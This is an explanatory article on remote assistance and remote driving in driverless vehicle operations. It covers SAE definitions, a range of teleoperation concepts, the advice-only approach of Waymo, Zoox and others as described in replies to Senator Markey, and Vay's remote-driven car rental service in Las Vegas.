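# Remote assistance and remote driving in driverless vehicle operations

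## What remote assistance and remote driving are

Driverless vehicles carry passengers and freight on public roads with nobody at the wheel. When an unmapped construction site, a badly parked van or an empty bag in the lane stops one, a person in an office helps it over a mobile network. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the vehicle's own computers continue to drive. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. "Teleoperation" covers both, though some writers use the term only for remote driving.

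### The driving task

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, publishes the standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. J3016 starts from the *dynamic driving task* (DDT), which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The DDT includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, recognising and classifying what is there, planning manoeuvres, signalling and sounding the horn. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave.

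An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. It may be able to do this only within certain limits, such as one district in daylight, which engineers call its operational design domain. SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A robotaxi is typically a Level 4 vehicle, which must drive within its domain without relying on a person to take over, and must stop safely when it cannot continue.

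The *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle with a failed system turns on its hazard flashers, steers to the road shoulder, parks and calls for emergency assistance. But the definition also covers a vehicle that simply stops in its path of travel. A car in its minimal risk condition can therefore still block traffic, and somebody then has to get it moving again.

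### The line between advising and driving

SAE International defines remote assistance (section 3.23) as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS performs the complete driving task even while it uses the advice. SAE gives two examples. In the first, a remote assistant provides a new path around road works. In the second, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Choosing the vehicle's destination is dispatching, not assistance, even when the same person does both jobs.

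Remote driving (section 3.24) is the real-time performance of "part or all" of the driving task by a remote driver, so someone who only works the brakes qualifies. A remote driver also has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. A remote driver can be inside the vehicle. For example, a person on the back seat who holds down a key-fob button while a Level 2 feature parks the car is a remote driver, because that person is the one watching for obstacles. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that vehicles should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver. According to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021), a Level 4 vehicle that needs only advice stays at Level 4, while one that needs remote driving drops to the range of Levels 1 and 2.

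The empty bag example shows a weakness in the definitions. Classifying objects is part of the driving task, and under remote assistance the ADS must perform all of that task. On a strict reading, an assistant may look at the bag but may not tell the vehicle what it is. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed this problem and found the matter unclear, but still counted such systems as remote assistance.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, based on the three stages of driving software. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path and speed, and then acts by sending commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. A person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the acting stage. The test does not depend on the operator's equipment, so someone turning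 a steering wheel could still be assisting if the vehicle's software treats the turn only as a suggestion to avoid the object ahead. This test handles the empty bag case better than the SAE wording does, but applying it requires knowing how the vehicle's software processes the input.

Sources also disagree on borderline cases, such as a button that lets a remote operator stop the vehicle. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) treats remote emergency braking as part of remote monitoring, while *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) puts it in a separate class, remote intervention. Shi and colleagues let a remote assistant deactivate a defective vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. It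 counts braking from beyond line of sight as remote driving, along with watching the road in readiness for such an intervention, so whoever presses the button would probably be a remote driver under its vocabulary.

Terminology also varies between documents. A proposal on United Nations vehicle rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses "remote intervention" for support to an ADS that is still performing the whole driving task, which is close to the opposite of an emergency stop. An industry guideline, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, lists clearing up confusion between remote assistance and remote driving among its aims.

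### The range from a confirmation to direct control

A remote operator's involvement can range from a single click to steering the vehicle, with several arrangements in between. Majstorović and colleagues describe six, and simply confirming a proposed manoeuvre is a seventh. They differ in who closes the control loop, meaning who continually compares where the vehicle is with where it should be and corrects the difference.

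| Arrangement | What the human sends | Who closes the control loop | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a proposal | A yes or no to a manoeuvre the ADS proposes | The ADS | The ADS goes on driving, waits or makes a safe stop |
| Labelling an object (perception modification) | A marked area with a label: free space or obstacle | The ADS | Without the label, the ADS keeps its own reading of the object |
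| Choosing among paths (interactive or collaborative planning) | A choice between paths the software has computed | The ADS | The ADS can finish a path it already has; otherwise it waits |
| Drawing waypoints (waypoint guidance) | Points on a camera image or map | The ADS, which may deviate from the points | As with a chosen path |
| Setting a trajectory (trajectory guidance) | A path with a speed for each stretch | The vehicle's controller follows the path; the human does the looking and planning | The vehicle stops at the end of the last stretch it received |
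| Sharing control | Continuous steering and pedal inputs | The human, with an onboard controller that can override | An onboard safety function has to stop the vehicle |
| Direct control | Continuous steering, throttle, brake and gear inputs | The human | An onboard safety function has to stop the vehicle |

The literature covers the last column of the table unevenly. The entries for the four kinds of assistance follow mostly from the design, in which the human sends one discrete message and the ADS does the rest. Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless trucks, said in a letter to a United States senator that if no assistant responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. For the driving entries, Shi and colleagues list a safe stop on connection loss among the functions of the vehicle's safety concept.

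Confirmation requires the least from the operator. In Waymo's *Fleet response*, for example, an agent may confirm which lane is closed by a row of cones. Labeling an object requires more visual information. The vehicle sends its list of detected objects and a map of free and occupied space, which the workstation displays in a 3D scene overlaid with live video. The operator then draws a polygon around the doubtful object. Once the operator approves the label, the vehicle treats that area as free or blocked and plans again.

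In path choice, the software generates many candidate paths, groups the similar ones and shows the operator the best of each group. After the operator picks one, the software optimises it again to clear obstacles and smooth the curve, and the vehicle follows it. With waypoints, the operator does more of the planning by clicking with a mouse to set a path, and the vehicle works out a trajectory along it that takes account of whatever its sensors detect. This often leads to stop-and-go driving. Path choice leaves the operator less planning to do, but *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) notes that it must be tightly coupled with the ADS software, which adds complexity and makes it harder to transfer to another manufacturer's system.

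Trajectory guidance is hard to classify. The vehicle turns its own wheels, but Majstorović and colleagues class it as remote driving because the human has taken over all the perception and planning. In one version, the operator sends trajectory segments a few metres long, and the vehicle stops if the next one doesn't arrive in time. In another, software converts every movement of the operator's steering wheel and pedals into a short trajectory that ends in a standstill. Trajectory guidance also counts as remote driving under the test of Shi and colleagues, because a finished trajectory goes to the controller and so enters at the acting stage.

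Under shared control, the operator uses a steering wheel, and an onboard controller blocks inputs that would cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road. This requires working perception software. Direct control works without that software, a major advantage when the ADS can no longer track its surroundings, but the operator has to drive with delayed video and a poorer sense of the scene than a driver in the seat would have.

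The more the human takes over, the less of the ADS has to be working. Advice suits a vehicle whose system has made one faulty judgement but otherwise works, which is common. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of Californian reports from December 2020 to November 2021 in which object detection accounts for 708 of 2,629 disengagements (occasions when the automation switched off) and path planning for 669.

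The same researchers asked eight experts from industry and research to rate the six surveyed concepts on five simulated scenes. The experts ranked all three assistance concepts above all three driving concepts for tolerance of a poor network, risk from operator error and mental demand. They ranked the driving concepts higher for controllability, with direct control first, partly because an assistant generally cannot revise a decision after sending it. For a left turn through busy oncoming traffic, the experts clearly preferred remote driving, and half of them thought relabelling objects could not solve the problem. Shared control came first overall because it fits the widest range of situations. These rankings are opinions from a small workshop rather than measurements of driving, and the experts assumed direct control came without collision avoidance, which must have lowered its ranking.

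### A lane blocked by a delivery truck

A Level 4 car is travelling down a two-lane street, and a delivery truck is stopped in its lane. The centre line is solid, and there is occasional oncoming traffic.

Under remote assistance, the ADS detects the truck and stops behind it. Its planner finds no permissible path, since the only way round crosses the line, so the car sends a request to a remote assistant. The assistant opens the camera feeds and sees that the truck's driver is unloading boxes and will be a while. The assistant decides that the car may cross the line and sends a path suggestion. The ADS checks the path against its sensor data, waits for a gap, steers out and goes round the truck. When a cyclist appears from in front of the truck, the ADS brakes without any input from the assistant, who may already be dealing with another car.

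Remote driving can begin the same way, with the ADS detecting the truck, stopping and requesting help. If a person drives the car remotely for the whole trip, that person spots the truck instead. The remote driver then takes over, decides to cross the line, chooses the gap and steers. When the cyclist appears, the remote driver has to see them on a screen and brake. At 30 km/h a car covers about 8.3 metres a second, so if network delays to the video and the command total 0.2 seconds, the car travels about 1.7 metres further before it slows, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. With shared control, the onboard controller might brake first. Once past the truck, the remote driver hands the task back to the ADS. If the connection fails halfway round, the car has to stop where it is, possibly in the oncoming lane, whereas under remote assistance an ADS that has already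 received its path suggestion can complete the manoeuvre.

Brecht and colleagues used a scene almost identical to this one in their workshop. Labelling objects and choosing among paths tied for first place, with shared control third and direct control fifth.

The assistance version works as described only while the car stays within its operational design domain. Shi and colleagues warn that advice can take a vehicle into an area the ADS would not have entered by itself, for example by causing it to disregard an object it had already detected. The ADS can then no longer avoid collisions reliably, so they hold that the assistant must monitor the vehicle continuously. If crossing a solid line falls outside the domain, the assistant must also watch for the cyclist and needs some way to stop the car, which comes close to what BSI counts as remote driving.

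The models differ on whether the person who decides that a car may cross a line is in some sense driving it, and on whether the vehicle will actually reject a bad suggestion. They also differ on who is legally responsible for a crash, what evidence supports the safety claims, how a stranded car gets off the road, and how many people the operation needs and at what cost.

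## The case for advice only, as Waymo, Zoox and Cruise make it

Waymo and Zoox, the robotaxi companies of Alphabet and Amazon, hold that the onboard system should do all the driving in normal service and that remote staff should only advise it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also planned for remote staff but has since closed. Much of the public detail comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies in February 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* is based on their replies. The replies are advocacy from companies that want to expand, and they omit several of the numbers he asked for, but they are specific about what remote staff may do.

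### A Waymo session, step by step

The vehicle starts the session by sending a request to Remote Assistance, Waymo's name for the service, when its ADS encounters an ambiguous situation. Waymo adds in its letter to Markey that the ADS may also send a request when it could confidently proceed, because the extra context is a useful safeguard.

Software then matches the request with an available agent who holds the right certification. Requests range from checking whether anyone is in the car, or whether the cabin is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, and the system gives them only the tools they have qualified to use. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification at once and needs remedial training to get it back.

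The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the vehicle has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation developed. In *Fleet response*, Waymo says an agent may confirm which lane some cones close off, which changes the car's route indirectly. The agent may also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that agents generally answer "multiple-choice questions". That describes the cones example, but it understates what an agent can do by proposing a path. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a car has to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, and the agent's guidance helps the car make more room than it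 otherwise would. An agent can therefore give the car new options, as well as help it choose among those it was already considering.

Next, the ADS checks the suggestion against what its sensors currently detect, and may follow, delay or reject it. In Waymo's example video, the car holds off on a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent suggests merging back onto the road, and the car does so. Waymo says it tests this checking function in every software release. Because Waymo chose the video, it shows that the function exists but not how reliable it is.

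When the ADS moves on, the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any vehicle in the fleet. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including network delay and the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". Some cars stop even after advice. A stopped car may resume by itself, or Waymo's roadside crew may have to retrieve it.

### Monitoring, unanswered requests and the Event Response Team

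In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejects a comparison between his agents and aircraft dispatchers. He says dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or group of vehicles and respond only to requests from the ADS. The chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gave the Senate commerce committee the same account that month. He called an agent's answer "just one additional input", though he agreed when Senator Markey asked whether people help the cars through difficult situations. Waymo reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry guideline.

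The lack of monitoring supports Waymo's argument, since a person who isn't watching the road can hardly be driving. But the ADS then has to recognise for itself when it needs help, which is a demanding task. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and no agent is watching to notice the error.

Waymo's second claim is that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. This is plausible for a system that asks early. A car that stops behind a van may send a request, then drive on when the van pulls away two seconds later. Waymo concludes that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the ADS performs.

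The point about the raw number is fair, but Waymo doesn't publish how often per mile an agent's answer changes what the car does, which would settle the matter. It treats such figures as trade secrets. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects them to keep falling. Without a starting figure, a reader can't tell whether the remaining need is trivial, because a fleet could resolve nine in ten requests without help and still depend on people many times a day for the rest.

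Waymo has a separate group, the Event Response Team, to handle collisions and dealings with police. The team works only in the United States, and its members are Waymo's most senior assistants. They speak with police and the rider, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. After a crash, they document the scene with photographs, police reports and sensor logs. Agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of Remote Assistance, don't do this work.

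When a Waymo car detects a possible collision, an alert should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds so that the operator can confirm it, but the ADS pulls over with or without the confirmation. Waymo's team has one tool that goes beyond advice, which prompts a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get off a fast road. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

### Zoox's TeleGuidance

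Zoox builds its own robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Its remote assistants, called TeleGuidance tacticians, use a tool that shows the sights and sounds the ADS detects and its planned next move. Tacticians may assess a scene, approve a route or suggest another one. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a *New York Times* description of a session at a construction zone. A message appears at the side of the technician's screen. The technician draws a line with the mouse, and the car receives it as a new route around the works.

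Zoox's account differs from Waymo's on monitoring. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says that tacticians monitor the fleet, although they are not "in the loop" for a particular car until its ADS asks for help. Zoox also tracks how busy they are, and if too many requests come in, it can bring in more tacticians, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Remote staffing can therefore limit how many rides Zoox offers, even if the safety of each ride doesn't depend on it.

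Zoox's boldest claim is that tacticians are not required to respond in real time to avoid a collision. It argues that the ADS can drive without any connection to TeleGuidance and can pull over by itself if it has to. It adds that the ADS keeps final control of the path, so if a tactician looking at old video gives advice that no longer fits the scene, the advice should cause no harm because the robotaxi "would not act upon" it.

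The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did not rely on the first reason alone when it let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads. Its letter (NHTSA, 2025) required a trained remote assistant to be on duty and attentive at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. This duty goes beyond answering questions, and under BSI's vocabulary the readiness to stop a car may already count as remote driving. Zoox can still say that its cars avoid collisions without the assistant.

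The same letter qualifies the statement that nobody drives a Zoox remotely. NHTSA permitted remote driving to recover or reposition a vehicle and for other short field operations. Zoox calls this "Rovebot operation". NHTSA also required Zoox to keep field staff available who could go to a vehicle and control it this way. The permission seems meant for staff near the vehicle, in which case Zoox's claim about its tacticians would still hold. Under SAE's definition, though, these staff are remote drivers however close they are to the vehicle.

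The permission expired on 4 August 2026. By then, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, NHTSA had granted Zoox a commercial exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, on the condition that all remote operators work in the United States. Zoox began paid rides in Las Vegas that month.

With the launch, Zoox published its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Zoox (2026) estimates how many miles its fleet will drive per collision, per injury and per death, and compares the estimates with human crash data for similar roads. Zoox must meet its targets before it releases new software, changes hardware or revises its operations. The estimates include the risk that a tactician makes an error or that the tactician's tools malfunction. The Next Web (2026) also noted that Zoox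 counts remote staff as part of the model.

This is better engineering than assuming that advice is harmless, but it is a little hard to reconcile with the letter to Markey. If the robotaxi reliably refused every piece of dangerous advice, a tactician's error would cause delay and add almost nothing to the risk of a crash. Zoox evidently thinks that risk is worth estimating. As a further defence, it has a separate collision checker, which uses its own perception software and can intervene against a path the main system has planned. But Zoox doesn't publish the size of the tactician term, and Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the whole framework is the company's own method and has no independent certification.

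NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a June 2026 incident that gives a rare view of how the car and a tactician divide the work. An empty Zoox drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under a tactician's guidance, and firefighters put out cones that closed two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles.

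The onboard system braked the car, as Zoox says it should, and the tactician helped with the recovery only after the car had stopped. But the problem was that the software failed to respond to the smoke, and remote advice did not keep the car out of the scene. The onboard system has to be good enough to handle the seconds before a stop without remote help.

Police and firefighters can telephone Zoox or speak to a remote operator through the audio system in the robotaxi's doors (Zoox, *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan*, 2025). The cabin has no controls, so nobody can get in and drive a stuck car away. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, told an audience in 2024 that a tow truck has to come if remote assistance fails (Fortune, 2024).

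### What became of Cruise

The advice-only position was less common among robotaxi developers in 2018. That year, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans* named GM Cruise, Toyota, Zoox and Nissan among the companies that planned to use teleoperation to some degree, which it described as people taking the wheel by remote control. It said Waymo's car, by contrast, could request advice from a person when unsure. Either Zoox later changed its plans or Axios used "teleoperation" loosely, which was common then and still is.

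Cruise did not survive to defend either model in the 2026 debate. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian underneath it in San Francisco, and the company scaled back its operations. General Motors then shelved the Origin, a purpose-built shuttle for which Cruise had sought but never received a federal exemption. By July 2026 Levin was calling Cruise "now-defunct" in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

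The dragging bears on the case for an onboard driver because a car that moves with a person trapped beneath it can do terrible harm in a few seconds, probably before anyone in an office has understood the video. Waymo's rule that the ADS pulls over after a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation, is therefore safe only if the sensors can detect whether somebody is under the car or in its way. Waiting for an agent's confirmation would help if the sensors missed someone, but in other cases it could leave a damaged car and its passengers in fast traffic.

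### Four other companies

Four other companies that answered Markey limit remote assistance in nearly the same way as Waymo and Zoox. They are the trucking company Aurora and three developers of automated driving for passenger services, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro. The table is based on their letters. Tesla, the remaining company, permits remote control as a last resort.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What they cannot do | What happens without a reply or a connection |
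|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck sends a request, for example at an unusual road closure | Steer, brake or accelerate | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Reach the controls for speed, braking, steering or path; override the ADS | May Mobility doesn't say what follows a missing reply; its system blocks expired commands |
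| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop at an emergency scene | Steer, brake or accelerate; take driving authority from the ADS | The vehicle moves to a safe position or holds one; field staff may go to it if remote help fails |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in unusual or ambiguous situations | Drive the vehicle directly | On a total loss of connection, the vehicle comes to a safe state |

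In an example from Aurora, a vehicle stops at a junction and the system notifies a specialist that it has stopped in the middle of its route. The specialist recognises that a traffic guard is directing vehicles down another street and tells the vehicle to go that way. Aurora stresses that the vehicle makes the turn itself, when it is appropriate.

The four letters differ more on what advice can allow a vehicle to do. May Mobility says that its staff may approve choices that take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". This is close to the situation that worried Shi and colleagues, in which advice leads a vehicle to do something its own software would not have attempted. May Mobility says the ADS must still validate the suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it.

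Motional sets a stricter limit, at least in its publicity. In its *Smart Choices*, a robotaxi that needs help stops safely and sends an agent the options it has generated. The agent approves one or draws another path, which takes seconds, and the vehicle checks for pedestrians and other traffic before it moves. The vehicle rejects any suggestion that breaks a driving rule, so it will not mount a curb or cut across a parking lot. But Motional also says a vehicle may request help because the only way forward would break a rule, for example by crossing a lane divider. If the limit is absolute, the agent can't solve that problem and the car stays where it is. Otherwise, the agent must have some authority to relax the rules, and Motional doesn't explain how much.

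Motional is also the only one of the four to quantify how the work has changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By March 2026, after improvements in lane changing and obstacle avoidance, the share had fallen to about 6%. This suggests that its software can now handle what was once the most common reason for requests for help. Motional attributes some of the improvement to the remote sessions, since paths that people have reviewed can become training data.

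The figure is a share of interactions, though, so it doesn't show how many there are. For example, Motional's cars might have needed help 100 times over some distance in 2022, with 90 requests for static obstacles and 10 for everything else. If the 10 stayed constant, a 6% share for static obstacles would mean the total had fallen to about 11 over the same distance, a large improvement. If the total stayed at 100, 94 requests would now have other causes. The percentages are consistent with either case. Motional's vehicles also typically have human supervision on board, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so the company's experience is a weaker guide to driverless service.

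### Why keep the driver on board

The main argument is about delay on the mobile network. Waymo says it has never used remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than advice is. If the onboard system controls the brakes, a slow network mostly makes the passenger wait longer.

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no study or federal standard that sets a dangerous level for remote assistance. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The staff collected comparable figures from other companies. May Mobility's delay is 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro's is 200. Zoox's worst case is 333 milliseconds. Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the agent and 80 on the way back.

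Markey's office treats the spread as a warning, and argues that an agent with a late picture could give outdated advice. The risk is real, but network delay is probably the smaller part of it. An agent takes seconds to look at a scene and decide, so the advice would be old even with a perfect connection. At 30 km/h, a cyclist covers about 2 metres in a quarter of a second and about 25 metres in three seconds. For remote assistance to be safe, the car has to check the scene again just before it moves. If that check can handle three seconds of human thought, it can also handle another tenth of a second of network delay from Manila or Michigan.

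The case for advice only then depends on how well the ADS can check the advice, and this part of the argument is weaker. The ADS requests help when it is uncertain about a scene, but the same ADS has to judge the answer. It can reject a path when a cyclist rides into it, because it can detect cyclists, but it is poorly equipped to reject a wrong answer about the thing it was uncertain of. The check does not catch every error. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

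The companies have a stronger argument in how their cars behave when the connection fails altogether. A Waymo car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, and Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe similar behaviour. Markey's office reads these provisions as an admission that the cars need people, and some trips can't continue without help. But a car that can stop safely by itself needs people only to finish its trip, which is a lesser dependence than needing them to avoid a crash. The distinction is weaker when the car stops in a live lane or in front of a fire engine.

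Aurora also makes a security argument. It built its trucks without any function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so it says neither its own staff nor an outside attacker can drive one remotely. An intruder in the assistance system could presumably still send false advice, so the companies also encrypt the connection and require agents to prove their identity. The vehicle would still check false advice before acting on it, whereas a remote driving system might carry out a false steering command without any check.

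The last argument is that giving advice takes fewer people than remote driving. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time and has to stay with it for as long as it needs driving. An assistant spends a few seconds on a request and is then free to help another car. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Not all of those vehicles are on the road at once, but 70 people would be too few to drive the ones that are. Waymo also says that requests grow more slowly than miles driven, so a larger fleet should need fewer agents per vehicle.

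The ratio is good evidence that people don't drive Waymo's cars. It is weaker evidence about how often the cars need advice, since a busy agent could answer hundreds of short requests in a shift. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. May Mobility said that the figures change quickly and that companies count them differently. Both points are true, but a common definition would solve the second. Until one exists, outsiders can confirm that each assistant serves many vehicles, but they can't work out how many more each could handle, or how many cars would be left waiting if hundreds needed help at once in a storm or a power cut.

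## The case for remote driving, as Vay makes it

Seventy people could not drive Waymo's fleet, so a company that relies on remote driving needs a way to keep many cars in use with few drivers. Vay, a Berlin company founded in 2018, does this by renting its cars out. A remote driver brings an empty electric car to the customer, the customer drives it, and a remote driver takes it away afterwards. Vay calls the service driverless because nobody is in the car on its way to and from the customer, although a person is driving it remotely. *Our remote driving-first approach*, an account of Vay's safety work by Hans, Walter and Ross, describes a remote driver who performs the entire driving task, including operating the turn signals and windscreen wipers.

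Vay argues that remote driving is a safer and quicker route than full automation to cars without an onboard driver. Vay says its chief executive, Thomas von der Ohe, previously worked on the launch of Zoox's first self-driving vehicle on public streets. Butcher (2021) quotes him as saying that cities and customers will trust the service because "a human is still in full control". Hans and colleagues add that people already know how to drive. A trained driver who meets roadworks or a crash scene can work out what is happening, while software may never have encountered anything like it.

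That is a fair point, and Waymo keeps human agents for much the same situations. Still, two of the drivers in Vay's *Introducing the Remote Drivers team* name the many construction sites in Las Vegas among the hardest parts of the job.

Vay argues that it can open for business sooner because it doesn't have to finish an ADS first. NVIDIA's *Driving Mobility Forward, Vay Brings Advanced Automotive Solutions to Roads* presents Vay's system as one that can work on real streets "now — not years from now". Vay also has a simpler commercial aim, to fix car-sharing. Customers of ordinary car-sharing services have to find a car nearby, walk to it, and look for a parking space at the other end, according to a profile of Vay by the EIB, the European Union's investment bank.

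### One rental in Las Vegas

Once Vay has checked a customer's licence and driving record, the customer can order a car in the app by dropping a pin inside the delivery area. According to Vay's *Help & FAQ*, deliveries run every day from 5:00 a.m. to 12:30 a.m. The app reserves a car at once, but the car doesn't move until a remote driver is free. At busy times the request waits in a queue, even if a charged car is parked a few streets away.

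Once a driver connects, the customer can follow the car on a map. The driver may have to stop around the corner from the pin or circle the nearby streets because of parking rules or traffic. If the customer isn't there, the driver waits a few minutes, then parks nearby if there is space. The first 20 minutes of parking are free.

The handover happens while the car is stationary. The customer unlocks the car with the app, gets into the driver's seat and hears the remote driver over a speaker. They must wait for the remote driver's confirmation before setting off. This is easier than a handover between software and a person in moving traffic, because neither side has to take over a manoeuvre that the other has begun. The remote driver then accepts another job on a second screen and waits a few minutes for the system to connect to the next car.

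The customer now has an ordinary rental. They can drive it out of the city, and they can lock it with the app and pay a lower rate while they shop. Vay's help page gives the maximum rental as 24 hours in one passage and 12 in another.

To hand the car back, the customer drives to a marked zone and requests a remote driver. According to the April 2026 version of Vay's *Help & FAQ*, the customer stays in the car until the remote driver connects and says over the speaker that they may get out. The remote driver then parks the car or takes it to the next customer. Customers can also walk to a parked car and park it themselves at the end, in which case the rental involves no remote driving. Vay's published ride totals don't separate these rentals from the others.

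The model can work with few drivers if rentals are long enough. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that delivery and collection take 10 minutes each, connecting to the car takes 3 minutes before each trip, and the customer keeps the car for two hours. The remote driver spends 26 minutes on a rental that occupies the car for well over two hours, so one driver could serve about five cars. If the customer keeps the car for only 15 minutes, the driver still spends 26 minutes, for about 35 minutes of use, and the advantage almost disappears. In March 2025 Vay had 15 remote drivers for 50 cars.

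Vay's cars are empty whenever a remote driver controls them, so a mistake can hurt a pedestrian or somebody in another vehicle but not a passenger. A Waymo car carries its customers through the whole trip. Vay's record in Las Vegas is therefore better evidence about driving empty cars remotely than about carrying people that way.

### The driving station and the car

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Taking on ‘teledriving’* (2025) describes the remote driver's station, which has a driver's seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens, with the rear views placed where a car's mirrors would be. Another screen on the right shows the route. A headset carries traffic noise and sirens from a microphone on the outside of the car, and the driver can use it to talk to the customer or to police.

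Vay's *How we make remote driving possible* describes exterior cameras that cover 360 degrees but doesn't give their number, which press reports put at four. Von der Ohe told the Review-Journal that the cars rely on cameras alone because "the human makes the decision for us". He said the equipment costs thousands of dollars, compared with roughly $150,000 for a robotaxi. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, accounts for some of the difference.

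The human can only make the decision if the video arrives, so Vay's cars depend on their connection in a way that Waymo's don't. Vay connects each car to several mobile networks at once, over 4G and 5G. In *MWC* (2023), Vay explains that if one network isn't good enough, the signal can still get through on another. Hans and colleagues say that Vay checks the connection in an area before allowing remote driving there, and adds areas gradually. Vay excludes highways and interstates.

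According to press reports, the cars' top speed under remote driving is just below 25 mph. Angelo, a Vay driver, broadly confirms this, saying he had to adapt to a 25 mph limit. At that speed, the car travels about 1.1 metres further before responding for every tenth of a second of delay, compared with 2.9 metres at 65 mph. The limit also reduces the harm in a crash, since a car at 25 mph has about 40% of the kinetic energy it would have at 40 mph.

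Because of the speed cap, the driver can't speed up to change lanes or get out of the way. Two of Angelo's colleagues mention that other road users sometimes lose patience too. The cap suits short deliveries on city streets but would suit a customer's trip across town much less well, which is another reason for the customer to drive that part.

### What happens when the connection fails

In more than 1,000 tests on private ground, Vay's engineers added different delays to the connection while remote drivers carried out various manoeuvres, and noted the range within which the drivers could still control the car safely. On the road, the car measures the delay itself. If the delay is too long, or lasts too long, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, to a complete stop if necessary. Hans and colleagues don't give the limits, so readers can't compare them with the 300 milliseconds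 that Senator Markey's staff cite as potentially dangerous for remote driving.

Two safety controllers, one in the station and one in the car, supervise all this. Vay says it developed their components up to ASIL-D, the strictest grade in the main safety standard for vehicle electronics and the one a car maker would apply to brakes or steering. It also says the car reacts to a severe failure within milliseconds.

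Where the car stops is a harder problem, because a Vay car that loses its connection, unlike a Waymo, also loses its driver. Hans and colleagues describe a controlled slowdown but don't mention the car looking for a parking space, and *Vay deployment of tele driven cars* (2024), a blog post about the service, guesses that the car would stop in its lane. That may be acceptable at 25 mph on a quiet street. But if several networks failed across the city at once, every car being driven remotely would presumably stop in its lane.

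### Selecting and training the drivers

Since the driver is the main safety system, much of Vay's case depends on whom it hires. Vay's *How we train our Remote Drivers for safety* lists a clean American licence and at least two years of professional driving as entry requirements. Angelo says he came to the job from a hotel front desk. Either the rule was introduced after he was hired, Vay defines professional driving broadly, or he left out part of his career.

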